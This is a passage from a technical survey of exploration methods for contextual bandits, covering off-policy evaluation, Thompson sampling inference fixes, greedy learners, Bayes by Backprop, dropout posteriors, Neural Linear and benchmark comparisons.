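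V(π) = (1/n) × Σ 1[π(xₜ) = aₜ] × rₜ / pₜ.

Inverse propensity scoring sums rewards over only the rounds in which the new rule would have made the same choice as the learner. It weights each reward by 1/p, where p is the probability that the learner took that action. The action's reward enters the sum a fraction p of the time, so the weight makes the estimate right on average. The method fails if p is zero for an action that the new rule would take, and it is very noisy if p is tiny. With epsilon-greedy, ε = 0.05 and ten actions, p is never below 0.005, so no weight exceeds 200.

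With Thompson sampling, the probability p of choosing an action can be so small, as for action 3 in the worked example, that the log contains no recent trials of that action. With a neural network, p also has no formula, so the designer has to estimate it from many posterior draws. Mixing a few uniformly random actions into Thompson sampling restores the minimum probability, but it also makes regret grow linearly again.

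Bietti and colleagues tested how much this matters by using the logs of several methods to estimate the loss of a rule that picks actions uniformly at random. With K actions, exactly one of them correct, the true loss is 1 − 1/K. Logs from epsilon-greedy gave good estimates, particularly on larger datasets. Logs from the methods that explored more efficiently gave poor ones, because those methods concentrated on the few actions that a good rule might take. Bietti and colleagues acknowledge that the test is extreme since few people want to evaluate a random rule. A new rule that mostly agrees with the one that produced the logs is much easier to evaluate.

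Random actions also help when the model is wrong. Suppose one story always has a click rate of 0.5, while another has a rate of 0.9 in the evening, when a fifth of visits occur, and 0.2 otherwise. A model that ignores the time of day estimates a rate of 0.34 for the second story, so the first looks better. Epsilon-greedy with ε = 0.05 still collects about 500 evening trials of the second story in every 100,000 rounds, so an analyst who later adds the time of day to the model can find that the story should be shown only in the evening. If trials of the story grow at the logarithmic rate, Thompson sampling with the same model makes about 44 evening trials in the first 100,000 rounds and only nine more in the next 900,000.

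Bietti and colleagues also used the recorded probabilities in training, weighting each squared prediction error by 1/pₜ. This makes the total an unbiased estimate of the error over all actions, including those the learner didn't take. With these weights, epsilon-greedy can learn the best rule its model can express, even if the model is wrong about the rewards. This requires only that the rounds be independent draws from a fixed distribution. Upper confidence bound methods and Thompson sampling assume more about the rewards, and their guarantees can fail if those assumptions are wrong.

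### Confidence intervals from Thompson sampling data

A hospital that has run a trial will also want a confidence interval for each treatment, or a test of whether two treatments differ. The textbook formulas assume that the number of patients on a treatment doesn't depend on the results. Thompson sampling violates this assumption. As with greedy choice, estimates that are too low tend to last longer than ones that are too high.

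The problem is worst when two actions are equally good, which is the null hypothesis in a test for a difference between them. Each action's share of the rounds then varies widely between runs, and *Stable Thompson Sampling* found that the usual confidence intervals contain the true mean less often than they should.

Yan and Zhong (2026), in *Optimism Stabilizes Thompson Sampling for Adaptive Inference*, trace this to a feedback loop. Let two equally good actions have n₁ and n₂ trials after t rounds, with reward noise of variance 1. The probability that Thompson sampling chooses action 1 next is

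Φ( √(n₂/t) × W₁ − √(n₁/t) × W₂ ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and Wₐ is √nₐ times the error of the average reward of action a. The error itself shrinks as trials accumulate, but Wₐ does not. Luck therefore keeps steering the choices however long the experiment runs, and the same luck enters the final estimates.

*Stable Thompson Sampling* fixes this by multiplying the posterior variance by a factor γ that grows slowly with the number of rounds. This divides the expression inside Φ by √γ, which pushes the choice between tied actions towards an even split. In the paper's simulations of 10,000 rounds with four actions, γ was about 9.7, so the draws were roughly three times as spread out as usual, and the intervals had close to the right coverage. The regret bound rises by at most a factor of γ, up to constants.

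The proof in *Stable Thompson Sampling* allows at most two actions to tie for best. Yan and Zhong removed this limit and showed that γ may grow arbitrarily slowly, as long as it grows without bound. They also proved that a second repair works. It leaves the variance unchanged and adds a bonus to each action's mean, which is larger for actions with fewer trials. With either repair, an analyst can use the ordinary sample mean and standard error.

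Yan and Zhong ran 5,000 simulations with six actions, three of them tied for best. The 95% intervals from standard Thompson sampling had coverage clearly below 95% at every experiment length they tried, while those from both repaired versions came close to 95%. In a separate test of whether two actions differ, standard Thompson sampling produced too many false positives. The repaired versions kept the rate near the intended 5% and were better at detecting real differences, but their regret was moderately higher. These results apply only to bandits without contexts, and Yan and Zhong leave linear models as an open problem.

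With epsilon-greedy, a simpler solution is to analyse only the rounds in which it picked an action at random. Past rewards did not influence those choices, so the textbook formulas apply. With ε = 0.05, two actions and 10,000 rounds, this leaves about 250 trials per action and ignores 95% of the data.

### When greedy choice is enough

Sometimes neither kind of exploration is necessary, because the contexts vary enough that even a greedy learner tries every action. Chapelle and Li suspected this in their advertising experiments. Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017), in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, proved it for two actions with linear rewards, where action a has expected reward x·βₐ in context x.

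A greedy learner with estimates b₁ and b₂ chooses action 1 when x·(b₁ − b₂) is positive. The estimates thus divide the contexts by a plane through the origin, with one action on each side. Bastani and colleagues assume that the contexts on either side of any such plane vary in every direction. Formally, there is a λ₀ > 0 such that for every vector u, the smallest eigenvalue of

E[ x xᵀ 1(x·u ≥ 0) ]

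is at least λ₀. They call this covariate diversity. It holds, for example, if each feature is independently +1 or −1 with equal probability.

Under this condition, the learner chooses each action in at least a fixed share of the rounds, however wrong its estimates are. The contexts in those rounds vary enough to determine all of the action's coefficients, so the estimates converge to the true values. If near-ties between actions are not too common, regret grows only logarithmically, which is the best possible rate.

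Adding a constant term to the model breaks the condition. If every context includes a feature that always equals 1, an action with a very low estimated baseline can lose to the other action in every context, and a greedy learner then never tries that action again. Most practical models include constant terms, such as the biases in neural networks. The proof also doesn't extend to more than two actions.

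Bastani and colleagues compared greedy choice with Thompson sampling and other methods on 1,000 simulated problems with two actions, three features and 10,000 rounds. With diverse contexts, greedy choice had the lowest regret, even when Thompson sampling had the correct prior. With a constant term added, greedy choice's average regret grew linearly because of a minority of bad runs. Their own method, Greedy-First, starts out greedy and switches to a method with deliberate exploration if the data for some action stop covering all directions. With a constant term, it switched in only 69 of the 1,000 runs when the action parameters came from the simpler of two distributions, and in 139 when they came from the other. In both cases, it had the lowest regret.

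The results on four medical datasets were similarly mixed. Greedy choice did best or tied for best on two of them, but on a third it got stuck choosing a worse option. The fourth concerned doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. Greedy choice did best on it by never giving the high dose. Very few patients needed that dose, so learning to identify them did not improve the overall score within the available data. However, the score counted every wrong dose equally, and Bastani and colleagues note that greedy choice would do poorly if mistakes on high-dose patients were penalized more heavily.

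### The Contextual Bandit Bake-off

Bietti and colleagues ran a much larger comparison on 525 classification datasets from the OpenML platform, 5 datasets in which an example can have several correct labels, and 3 with graded costs. To turn a dataset into a bandit, they treated each label as an action and revealed only the loss of the label the learner chose. All methods used linear models and updated them after every example.

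Besides greedy choice and epsilon-greedy, they tested three main methods:

- RegCB is an upper confidence bound method. It considers all models that fit the past data nearly as well as the best one, and takes the action with the lowest loss that any of them predicts.
- Cover-NU trains several rules, rewards them for disagreeing with each other, and explores only among the actions they choose.
- Bagging approximates Thompson sampling. It trains several models on randomly reweighted copies of the data and chooses each action with a probability based on how many models favor it.

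The table gives results on 330 datasets. Bietti and colleagues tuned the learning rate on every dataset but chose the other settings without using these 330. Each entry is the number of datasets on which the row's method did significantly better than the column's, minus the number on which it did significantly worse.

| Method | Against greedy | Against bagging | Against epsilon-greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
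| RegCB | +7 | +49 | +68 |
| Greedy | – | +50 | +54 |
| Cover-NU | −10 | +22 | +57 |
| Bagging | −50 | – | +17 |
| Epsilon-greedy | −54 | −17 | – |

With a loss of −1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, RegCB came first and greedy choice was a close second. When the losses were 0 and 1 instead, Cover-NU overtook greedy choice, and RegCB's lead over greedy choice grew to 64. When Bietti and colleagues tuned all settings on each dataset, using the original losses, Cover-NU came first. Epsilon-greedy came last in all of these comparisons.

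The collection favors methods that explore little. Of the 525 classification datasets, 404 have only two actions, and 364 have at most about 1,000 examples, which leaves little time to benefit from exploration. The examples also come in random order, so the reward distribution doesn't change over time.

The Bake-off is weak evidence about Thompson sampling, because bagging with a handful of linear models is a crude substitute for a posterior. One set of runs used only four models, so an action that none of them ranked first could not be chosen. Bagging's results against epsilon-greedy also varied by dataset. It had 25 more significant wins than losses on the 43 test datasets with at least 10,000 examples, but six more losses than wins on the 89 with three or more actions.

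*Instance-Dependent Complexity of Contextual Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* (2020) used the same kind of collection and separated out the harder problems. RegCB was again the best method over all datasets. On datasets with at least three actions, greedy choice had fewer significant wins than significant losses against each of the six other methods, with a difference of six against epsilon-greedy.

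## Sampling a network's weights with Bayes by Backprop and dropout

The simplest way to sample a whole network is to draw each weight independently, using the mean-field approximation. Chapelle and Li used this approximation in 2011 in their logistic regression for adverts.

### One Gaussian per weight

Their model stores a mean mᵢ and a precision qᵢ for each weight, where the precision is 1 divided by the variance. Every mean starts at 0 and every precision at a constant λ. After each hour of traffic, the learner updates both:

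1. It finds the weights w that minimise ½ Σ qᵢ(wᵢ − mᵢ)² + Σ ln(1 + exp(−yⱼ w·xⱼ)), where yⱼ is 1 if the j-th advert shown got a click and −1 if it did not. The first sum penalises moving away from the old means, and the second penalises bad predictions of the new clicks. The solution becomes the new means.
2. It adds Σ xⱼᵢ² pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) to the precision of weight i, where xⱼᵢ is the value of feature i and pⱼ is the predicted probability of a click.

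This is a Laplace approximation, which sets the spread by how sharply the posterior curves around its peak. Suppose a feature with value 1 appears 1,000 times, with a predicted click rate of 1%. The precision of its weight then rises by 9.9, and if λ is 1, the standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.30. The weight of a feature that never appears keeps its original spread, so adverts with new features get more varied predictions.

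Chapelle and Li used real page views and adverts from Yahoo and simulated only the clicks. The learner received about 13,000 page views an hour for four days and chose an advert for each from up to 5,910 candidates, with an average of 1,364. All methods used the same model and hourly updates and differed only in how they chose an advert. One of them, LinUCB, is an upper confidence bound rule for linear models.

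| Method | Settings | Regret (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | standard deviations × 0.25, 0.5, 1 | 4.45, 3.72, 3.81 |
| LinUCB | margin of 0.5, 1, 2 standard deviations | 4.99, 4.22, 4.14 |
| Epsilon-greedy | ε = 0.005, 0.01, 0.02 | 5.05, 4.98, 5.22 |
| Greedy | – | 5.00 |
| Random | – | 31.95 |

Unmodified Thompson sampling had 24% less regret than greedy choice, while epsilon-greedy had about the same regret as greedy choice. A random advert loses about 27 percentage points more than a greedy one, so with ε = 0.02 the random adverts should add 0.54 points of regret. The measured increase was only 0.22, which suggests that the extra data recovered about 0.32 points, less than the random adverts lost. The results don't include margins of error, so the smallest differences may be noise.

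Halving the standard deviations of the draws reduced regret slightly, from 3.81 to 3.72. In Chapelle and Li's simulations of a context-free bandit with ten actions, narrower posteriors also often lowered regret at first, but a few runs went very badly, and average regret was higher in the long run. An approximate posterior that understates uncertainty can therefore look good in a short test.

### Delayed feedback

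Websites usually process clicks in batches. Until the next batch arrives, an upper confidence bound rule has no new data, so it keeps making much the same choice, even if that choice is bad. Thompson sampling draws a new sample from the posterior each round, so it tries several plausible actions between batches.

Chapelle and Li measured the difference with ten actions and no contexts. In each round, a new action replaced one of the ten with probability 1 in 1,000. The figures are regrets averaged over 100 runs of a million rounds each.

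| Rounds between updates | Upper confidence bound | Thompson sampling | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24,145 | 9,105 | 2.65 |
| 32 | 28,148 | 9,451 | 2.98 |
| 100 | 37,141 | 11,550 | 3.22 |
| 316 | 77,687 | 21,594 | 3.60 |
| 1,000 | 226,220 | 59,256 | 3.82 |

Delaying feedback by 32 rounds barely affected Thompson sampling. A delay of 1,000 rounds made both Thompson sampling and the upper confidence bound rule perform much worse, especially the latter.

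They then tested delays of 10, 30 and 60 minutes on real clicks from Yahoo's front page. The log covered over 34 million visits in June 2009. On each visit, the site had picked a story at random from a pool of about 20, which allowed a fair estimate of how other rules would have done. Each story had its own logistic regression with 21 weights. The upper confidence bound rule did well with the shortest delay but lost many clicks as the delay grew. With a 60-minute delay, Thompson sampling was significantly better than the other methods. *Neural Contextual Bandits Under Delayed Feedback Constraints* (2025) proposed a version of Thompson sampling for neural networks when rewards arrive late.

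### How Bayes by Backprop works

In *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015) used independent Gaussians for the weights of networks with hidden layers. Their method, Bayes by Backprop, learns the spread of each weight by gradient descent. It stores two numbers per weight, a mean μ and a number ρ that sets the standard deviation through σ = ln(1 + exp(ρ)), which is positive for any ρ. The network therefore has twice as many parameters to train as an ordinary one.

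Training tries to bring the approximate posterior q(w) close to the exact posterior p(w | D). It measures the distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of ln(q(w) / p(w | D)) over draws from q. The exact posterior contains the integral over all weights that nobody can compute. But this integral adds only a constant to the divergence, and the constant doesn't depend on μ or σ. Dropping it leaves the cost

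F = KL[q(w) ‖ p(w)] − E[ln p(D | w)],

where the average E is over draws from q. The first part, the complexity cost, is the divergence from the prior. The second is the likelihood cost, which is high if typical draws predict the logged rewards badly.

A model with a single weight shows how this cost sets the spread. Let the weight be the mean reward of one action, with a Gaussian prior of standard deviation s, and let the learner have n rewards with noise of standard deviation τ. The terms of F that involve σ are

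−ln σ + σ²/(2s²) + nσ²/(2τ²).

The logarithmic term decreases as the distribution widens, while the other two terms increase. The minimum is at σ² = 1/(1/s² + n/τ²), which is exactly the posterior variance. With s = 1, τ = 0.5 and 100 rewards, σ is about 0.05.

With several weights, the result is exact only if the weights are independent in the true posterior. If two weights have a correlation of 0.9, the loss is lowest when each standard deviation is 44% of its true value. *Learning Structural Weight Uncertainty for Sequential Decision-Making* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2018) criticises independent Gaussians for this reason. Blundell and colleagues acknowledged that underestimating uncertainty could lead to too little exploration, but reported not seeing this in practice.

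In a real network, the average in F has no formula, so each training step estimates it from a draw:

1. Draw a standard normal number z for each weight.
2. Set the weight to w = μ + σz.
3. Run the data through the network with these weights and compute f = ln q(w) − ln p(w) − ln p(D | w), which equals F on average.
4. Use ordinary backpropagation to find g = ∂f/∂w.
5. Subtract a small multiple of g + ∂f/∂μ from μ, and the same multiple of g × z / (1 + exp(−ρ)) + ∂f/∂ρ from ρ.

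Step 2 is the "reparameterisation trick". Because all the randomness is in z, the weight is a smooth function of μ and ρ, and gradients can pass through it. If predictions get worse when a weight moves away from its mean in either direction, the data's contribution to g tends to have the same sign as z, so their product is usually positive and σ shrinks. If a weight hardly affects the predictions, the data's contribution is close to zero, and σ moves towards the prior's spread.

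In practice, each step uses a small batch of data, so the complexity cost has to be divided among the batches. With 64 batches, applying it in full to each one would give the prior 64 times too much influence. In the single-weight example, this would make σ up to eight times too large, and the learner would explore far too much. An even split is enough to prevent this, but Blundell and colleagues got good results by putting about half of the complexity cost on the first batch, a quarter on the second, and so on.

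The prior also matters. "Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks" used a mixture of two Gaussians centred on zero, one wide and one very narrow, which lets most weights stay near zero while a few grow large. On a standard handwritten-digit recognition test, a network with two layers of 1,200 units had an error rate of 1.32% with this prior and 2.04% with a single Gaussian. The prior's settings were chosen using 10,000 digits set aside for validation, but a bandit learner has no such data when it starts.

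For Thompson sampling, the learner draws a full set of weights from q in each round and trains further after each reward. At the start, q is close to the prior and the choices are nearly uniform. As σ shrinks for the weights that matter, the choices become more predictable.

### The mushroom task

Blundell and colleagues tested this loop on a public dataset of 8,124 mushrooms. In each round, the learner sees the features of one mushroom and decides whether to eat it.

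| Action | Edible mushroom | Poisonous mushroom |
|---|---|---|
| Eat | 5 | −35 or 5 with equal chance (−15 on average) |
| Abstain | 0 | 0 |

They measured regret against an oracle that eats every edible mushroom and no poisonous ones. Passing up an edible mushroom adds 5 to the regret, and eating a poisonous one adds 15 on average.

All the learners used networks with two hidden layers of 100 units. The input was the mushroom's features plus a code for the action, and the output was the expected reward. A buffer held the last 4,096 rounds, and after each round the learner took 64 training steps on random batches of 64 from the buffer. The experiment compared Bayes by Backprop with epsilon-greedy at ε = 0, 1% and 5%, averaging the results over five runs.

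Bayes by Backprop ate in some rounds and abstained in others from the beginning, and it soon made almost no mistakes, so its regret curve became nearly flat. The purely greedy learner ate nothing for about the first 1,000 rounds, then suddenly began to eat and did much better. The learner with ε = 5% explored too much.

The payoffs explain the slow start. About 52% of the mushrooms in the dataset are edible, so eating without looking earns

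0.52 × 5 − 0.48 × 15 = −4.6 per mushroom.

A network that can't yet tell the mushrooms apart learns to predict a negative reward for eating and zero for abstaining. A greedy learner then always abstains, earning about 2.6 less reward per round than the oracle, or 2,600 less over 1,000 rounds. Eating is worthwhile only if a mushroom is at least 75% likely to be edible, and abstaining gives no information about whether it is. Blundell and colleagues suggest that the greedy learner stopped abstaining every time because training on one mushroom also changed the predictions for others.

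A random action is wrong half the time, so it loses ½ × (0.52 × 5 + 0.48 × 15) = 4.9 on average. With ε = 5%, random actions lose 0.25 per round, or about 12,000 over 50,000 rounds, even if the network's own choices are perfect. After roughly 10,500 rounds, these losses equal those from the greedy learner's slow start. With ε = 1%, that takes over 50,000 rounds.

In *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, a student replication at Cambridge, Flamich, Matejovičová and Biggio (2019) found the same pattern over 50,000 rounds. Bayes by Backprop did best, and greedy choice did better than epsilon-greedy with an epsilon of either 1% or 5%.

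However, the experiment used only one dataset with two actions, and the payoffs heavily penalize a learner that starts out greedy. It also kept ε constant, although a decaying ε would have avoided most of the regret from random actions late in the run. Bayes by Backprop did well on mushrooms but poorly in a larger benchmark in 2018.

The method also departed from pure Thompson sampling by drawing two sets of weights in each round and averaging their predictions. In the earlier two-action example, this would reduce the chance of trying the uncertain action from 31% to 25%. The buffer, in contrast, increases exploration, because it holds at most 4,096 rounds and the approximate posterior stops gaining data once it is full.

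Later versions of the mushroom task changed the payoffs, so their results aren't directly comparable. Zhang, Li and colleagues replaced the penalty of −35 with −10. Eating every mushroom then earns 1.4 on average, which removes the trap that caught the greedy learner. Their method, which keeps a set of networks and models dependence between weights, had the lowest final regret, ahead of epsilon-greedy with ε of 0, 1% and 3%. Wu, Xuan and Lu (2024), in *Functional Stochastic Gradient MCMC for Bayesian Neural Networks*, kept the −35 penalty but tested it at probabilities of 40%, 50% and 60%. Over 10,000 rounds, Bayes by Backprop had higher regret than their method in all three cases. Their method draws samples by adding noise to gradient steps, and it puts the prior on the network's predictions instead of its weights.

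### Dropout as a posterior draw

Dropout produces an approximate posterior draw with even less computation. This common training technique sets randomly chosen hidden units to zero for each training example, so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any one of them. Dropout is normally turned off after training, but Gal and Ghahramani (2015) proposed leaving it on in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*. Each random pattern of dropped units, or mask, gives a slightly different network, which the learner treats as a posterior draw.

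Their justification uses the same kind of objective as Bayes by Backprop. Setting a unit to zero has the same effect as setting all its outgoing weights to zero, so a random mask defines a distribution over weights in which each column of a weight matrix is either kept or set to zero. They showed that ordinary dropout training with a penalty on large weights approximately minimises the KL divergence between this distribution and the posterior of a deep Gaussian process, a distribution over functions built in layers. Unlike independent Gaussians, a mask makes all the weights leaving a unit vary together. It also adds no parameters, and a network already trained with dropout needs no further training.

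The learner must use the same dropout mask for all K actions in a round, as with any posterior draw. Gal and Ghahramani recommend averaging over many masks, but only for prediction.

Gal and Ghahramani tested one dropout mask per decision in a small simulated world, where an agent with nine "eyes" and five possible movements had to reach red circles and avoid green ones. This is reinforcement learning rather than a bandit problem, because each movement affects what the agent sees next. The dropout agent and an epsilon-greedy agent both made random moves for the first 25 batches. After that, the dropout agent reached an average reward above 1 within 25 batches, while the epsilon-greedy agent took 175. But the dropout agent stopped improving after about 1,000 batches. Gal and Ghahramani attributed this to the random moves it was still making, whereas the epsilon-greedy agent had stopped exploring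 by then.

### Why a fixed dropout rate keeps exploring

This plateau points to a basic problem. The dropout rate is a setting chosen by the designer, so the amount of randomness in the masks doesn't depend on how much data the learner has. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrated the consequences with a linear network of d units that estimates a single mean. If the dropout rate is δ, the mean m and standard deviation σ of the network's predictions satisfy

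σ = m × √( δ / (d(1 − δ)) ).

This formula does not include the number of observations. Suppose two actions succeed with probability 0.6 and 0.5, and each has its own 50 units with a dropout rate of 0.5. The predictions have standard deviations of about 0.085 and 0.071, however many observations the learner has. The worse action has the higher draw in about 18% of rounds, which loses an average of 0.018 successes per round, or 18,000 over a million rounds.

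The formula also ties the spread to the size of the prediction. An action with an average reward near zero gets almost no spread, even if the learner has tried it only once. A proper posterior would be wide after one trial and narrow after a thousand, regardless of its mean.

Osband and colleagues proved more generally that if a network's training minimises an average loss plus a fixed penalty on the weights, the dropout distribution stays the same when every data point appears in the log a thousand times instead of once. They admit that this result is somewhat contrived. In Gal and Ghahramani's derivation, for instance, the penalty should shrink as the data grow, so repeating the data would change the trained weights. This objection doesn't apply to the linear example, because its formula holds for any penalty.

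They also proved that dropout has linear regret on a bandit with two actions and a fixed gap between their success rates. The proof relies on the fixed chance that a mask removes every unit behind one action's prediction, in which case the choice depends only on the other action's prediction or a coin toss. This chance is tiny for a wide network, so the bound is a poor guide to the size of the regret, and the calculation with 50 units gives a better idea.

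A network with hidden layers can also learn weights that keep the better action ahead under almost every dropout mask, so the remaining randomness rarely changes the choice. But there is no general reason for this to happen at the rate good exploration requires. When Osband and colleagues trained a small nonlinear network on a regression task, the spread of its dropout predictions did not converge as they added data.

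### Learning the dropout rate

A natural remedy is to let the rate fall as data accumulate. Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017), in *Concrete Dropout*, made the rate δ a trainable parameter. For one layer with K units and N data points, the relevant part of the training cost is

average prediction loss − (K/N) × H(δ), with H(δ) = −δ ln δ − (1 − δ) ln(1 − δ).

The full objective also includes a penalty on the weights. H is largest at δ = 0.5, so the second term pushes the rate towards one half. The prediction loss is usually smaller at a lower rate, since dropping units adds noise to the predictions. With little data, K/N is large and the rate stays high. As N grows, this push weakens and the rate falls.

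Because a unit is either present or absent, gradient descent can't adjust δ directly. Concrete Dropout therefore replaces the on-off choice with a number z that is usually close to 0 or 1:

z = sigmoid( [ln δ − ln(1 − δ) + ln u − ln(1 − u)] / t ).

Here u is a random number between 0 and 1, t is a small constant, and a value of z near 1 means the unit is almost completely dropped. As in Bayes by Backprop, all the randomness is in a separate variable, here u, so gradients can pass through to δ.

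Gal and colleagues tested this on noisy points around a straight line, using three hidden layers of 1,024 units. The learned dropout rates were close to 0.5 with 10 points and between 0.2 and 0.4 with 10,000. The spread of the predictions also shrank as the data grew. A thousand times more data should make a typical posterior about 32 times narrower, but in the linear example, lowering the rate from 0.5 to 0.2 would only halve the spread. The rest of the narrowing has to come from changes in the weights. Osband and colleagues note that Concrete Dropout has no guarantee of how quickly it approaches the exact posterior or how large its error is.

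Collier and Urdiales Llorens (2018), in *Deep Contextual Multi-armed Bandits*, combined a learned dropout rate with Thompson sampling at HubSpot, a marketing software company. One task was to choose the time of day to send an email so that the recipient would open it, click or reply. Their networks had two hidden layers of 256 units. The learner drew one dropout mask per round and used it for every action, and it retrained only after 128, 256, 512 examples and so on.

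They reported results on two simulated tasks. The first used the mushroom data with milder payoffs. Eating an edible mushroom earned 1, eating a poisonous one earned 0, and abstaining earned 1 half the time. The second was a casino with 32 slot machines, each labeled with a binary number. Machines with an even number of ones in their label paid out 70% of the time and the others 30%, a rule that a linear model can't learn. The learner saw one machine's label and could play either that machine or a random one.

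| Method | Mushroom regret | Casino regret |
|---|---|---|
| Learned dropout rate | 252 | 1,258 |
| Fixed dropout rate | 658 | 1,536 |
| Epsilon-greedy, ε = 5% | 1,718 | 2,718 |
| Thompson sampling without contexts | 24,048 | 25,102 |

Learning the dropout rate instead of fixing it cut regret by 62% on the mushroom task but by only 18% on the casino task. The network with a fixed rate also solved the mushroom task quickly, which fits the idea that a network can learn to make good choices under most dropout masks.

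The comparison with epsilon-greedy is less impressive than it looks, because 5% of epsilon-greedy's actions were random throughout. In the mushroom task, a wrong choice loses 0.5 on average. A learner that ignored the features and ate everything would lose about 0.24 per round, so a regret of 24,048 corresponds to roughly 100,000 rounds. Over those rounds, the random actions would add about 1,250 to epsilon-greedy's regret. Without them, its regret would have been around 470, lower than with the fixed dropout rate but still nearly twice as high as with the learned one, assuming the network would have learned equally well without the random trials. Collier and Urdiales Llorens did not test a decaying ε, which would have shown how much of the remaining advantage came from better exploration.

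## The 2018 benchmark of approximate posteriors

The mushroom and casino experiments compared one new method with a few simple rules on one or two tasks. In *Deep Bayesian Bandits Showdown*, Riquelme, Tucker and Snoek (2018) tested the main kinds of approximate posterior on the same tasks with the same network. They also tested linear models, whose posterior they could compute exactly.

### Eight datasets and one network

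They turned eight datasets into contextual bandits:

| Dataset | What the learner chooses | Features | Actions | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | eat or abstain | 22 | 2 | 50,000 |
| Statlog | state of a space shuttle's radiator system | 9 | 7 | 43,500 |
| Covertype | type of forest cover | 54 | 7 | 150,000 |
| Financial | share portfolio | 21 | 8 | 3,713 |
| Jester | joke to recommend | 32 | 8 | 19,181 |
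| Adult | a person's occupation | 94 | 14 | 45,222 |
| Census | a person's occupation | 389 | 9 | 250,000 |
| Song | period in which a song came out | 90 | 10 | 250,000 |

On Statlog, Covertype, Adult and Census, a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong answer earns 0. Mushroom uses the same payoffs as Blundell and colleagues. Financial uses real share prices but invented portfolios, and each portfolio's reward is a linear function of the context.

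The networks all had two hidden layers of 100 units and one output per action. The learner tried each action three times, then chose actions by its own rule. Every 20 rounds, it usually trained for 20 or 100 steps, each on a random batch of 512 past rounds. Riquelme and colleagues let it keep all its data because limiting the memory caused catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses what it learned from older examples. They repeated each experiment 50 times, each time with the contexts in a new order.

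A company that starts a new bandit can't tune the learning rate on it beforehand. The benchmark therefore included three versions of most methods: one with settings guessed in advance, one tuned on Mushroom and one tuned on Statlog. Including the linear models and a learner that always chose at random, there were 53 entries.

### How Neural Linear works

One of the entries, Neural Linear, uses a network to transform the context and exact Bayesian linear regression to decide. Each round goes as follows:

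1. The learner runs the context through the network and takes the 100 outputs of the last hidden layer as a feature vector z.
2. For each action, it draws a noise variance σ² from an inverse gamma distribution with parameters a and b, then draws weights β from a Gaussian with mean μ and covariance σ²Σ.
3. It takes the action with the highest β·z and observes the reward.
4. It updates the regression for that action.
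5. Every 20 rounds, it also trains the network further, recomputes the features of all past contexts and refits every regression.

Let Z be the matrix whose rows are the feature vectors from the n rounds in which the learner took a given action, and let y be the rewards from those rounds. With a prior mean of zero, the posterior for that action is

Σ = (ZᵀZ + λI)⁻¹

μ = ΣZᵀy

a = a₀ + n/2

b = b₀ + ½(yᵀy − μᵀΣ⁻¹μ).

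The constants λ, a₀ and b₀ define the prior. The last bracket measures the variation in rewards that the regression leaves unexplained, so b/a approaches the noise variance as data accumulate. Drawing σ² as well as β makes the learner explore more at the start, while the noise level is still uncertain.

Suppose one hidden unit always outputs 1, and another outputs 1 in 1% of contexts and 0 in the rest. After 1,000 trials of an action, with λ = 0.25, the predicted reward varies between draws with a standard deviation of 0.03σ in ordinary contexts and 0.31σ in the rare ones. The learner therefore keeps exploring the action in the rare contexts after it has mostly stopped elsewhere.

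The network's own output weights play no part in the choice. Keeping the regressions separate from the network makes an exact posterior over the regression weights practical to compute. On Statlog, the network has 11,807 weights, and a full covariance matrix over all of them would have 139 million entries. The seven regressions need only 70,000 entries in total. The separation also makes incomplete training less harmful, because the uncertainty about the regression weights is still correct for the network's features, even when those features are poor.

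However, Neural Linear's uncertainty estimate leaves out uncertainty about the network's features, which it treats as known even though different data would have produced different ones. In *Richer Bayesian Last Layers with Subsampled NTK Features*, Calvo-Ordoñez, Plenk and colleagues (2026) show that last-layer methods underestimate epistemic uncertainty for this reason. Their method estimates how the prediction would respond to changes in the earlier layers, approximates that response as a linear function of the last layer's features, and uses the approximation to transform those features. They prove that the resulting variance is never smaller than that of the standard method, and the computation still involves only a matrix the size of the last layer.

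Another problem is memory, because each training session changes the features and the learner needs all past contexts to compute a new regression. *Efficient Online Bayesian Inference for Neural Bandits* (2021) notes that a small buffer saves memory and time but risks catastrophic forgetting. Nabati, Zahavy and Mannor (2021), in *Online Limited Memory Neural-Linear Bandits with Likelihood Matching*, keep a small buffer. To carry the old uncertainty over to the new features, they look for a prior covariance that gives the buffered contexts the same predictive variance as before. Their method performed about as well as one with unlimited memory.

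### The ranking

The table gives the average rank over the eight datasets (lower is better) and the regret on five of them, as a percentage of the regret from choosing at random. The regrets are for the guessed settings. The ranks in brackets are for the versions tuned on Mushroom and on Statlog.

| Method | Mean rank | Mushroom | Statlog | Covertype | Financial | Jester |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
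| Exact linear posterior | 13.9 (16.8, 18.1) | 2.4 | 7.3 | 34.0 | 5.7 | 61.9 |
| Neural Linear | 22.0 (22.4, 17.4) | 2.2 | 0.9 | 29.9 | 11.4 | 75.4 |
| Bootstrapped networks | 22.4 (22.6, 22.9) | 5.6 | 0.7 | 26.2 | 9.2 | 73.4 |
| Epsilon-greedy network | 23.6 (24.4, 23.2) | 5.0 | 2.1 | 27.4 | 12.4 | 69.7 |
| Greedy network | 28.7 (29.8, 30.7) | 6.7 | 2.9 | 27.7 | 12.7 | 69.9 |
| Dropout | 30.5 (20.3, 26.4) | 5.6 | 2.4 | 30.7 | 17.6 | 66.2 |
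| Bayes by Backprop | 39.8 (37.5, 34.4) | 3.6 | 12.6 | 58.2 | 22.6 | 71.4 |

The exact linear posterior had the best mean rank of all 53 entries, even though a linear model fits some of these tasks badly. On Statlog, for example, the exact linear posterior had eight times the regret of Neural Linear. Part of its success comes from the linear model rather than the posterior. An epsilon-greedy linear learner with ε = 0.01 had a mean rank of 18.1, better than any network method with guessed settings. Without the random actions, its mean rank was 25.3.

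Among the network methods with guessed settings, only Neural Linear and the bootstrap ranked above the epsilon-greedy network. All three versions of Bayes by Backprop ranked in the bottom half. Bayes by Backprop beat both the greedy and the epsilon-greedy network on Mushroom, the task on which Blundell and colleagues had introduced it, so their result was reproduced there but didn't carry over to the other datasets.

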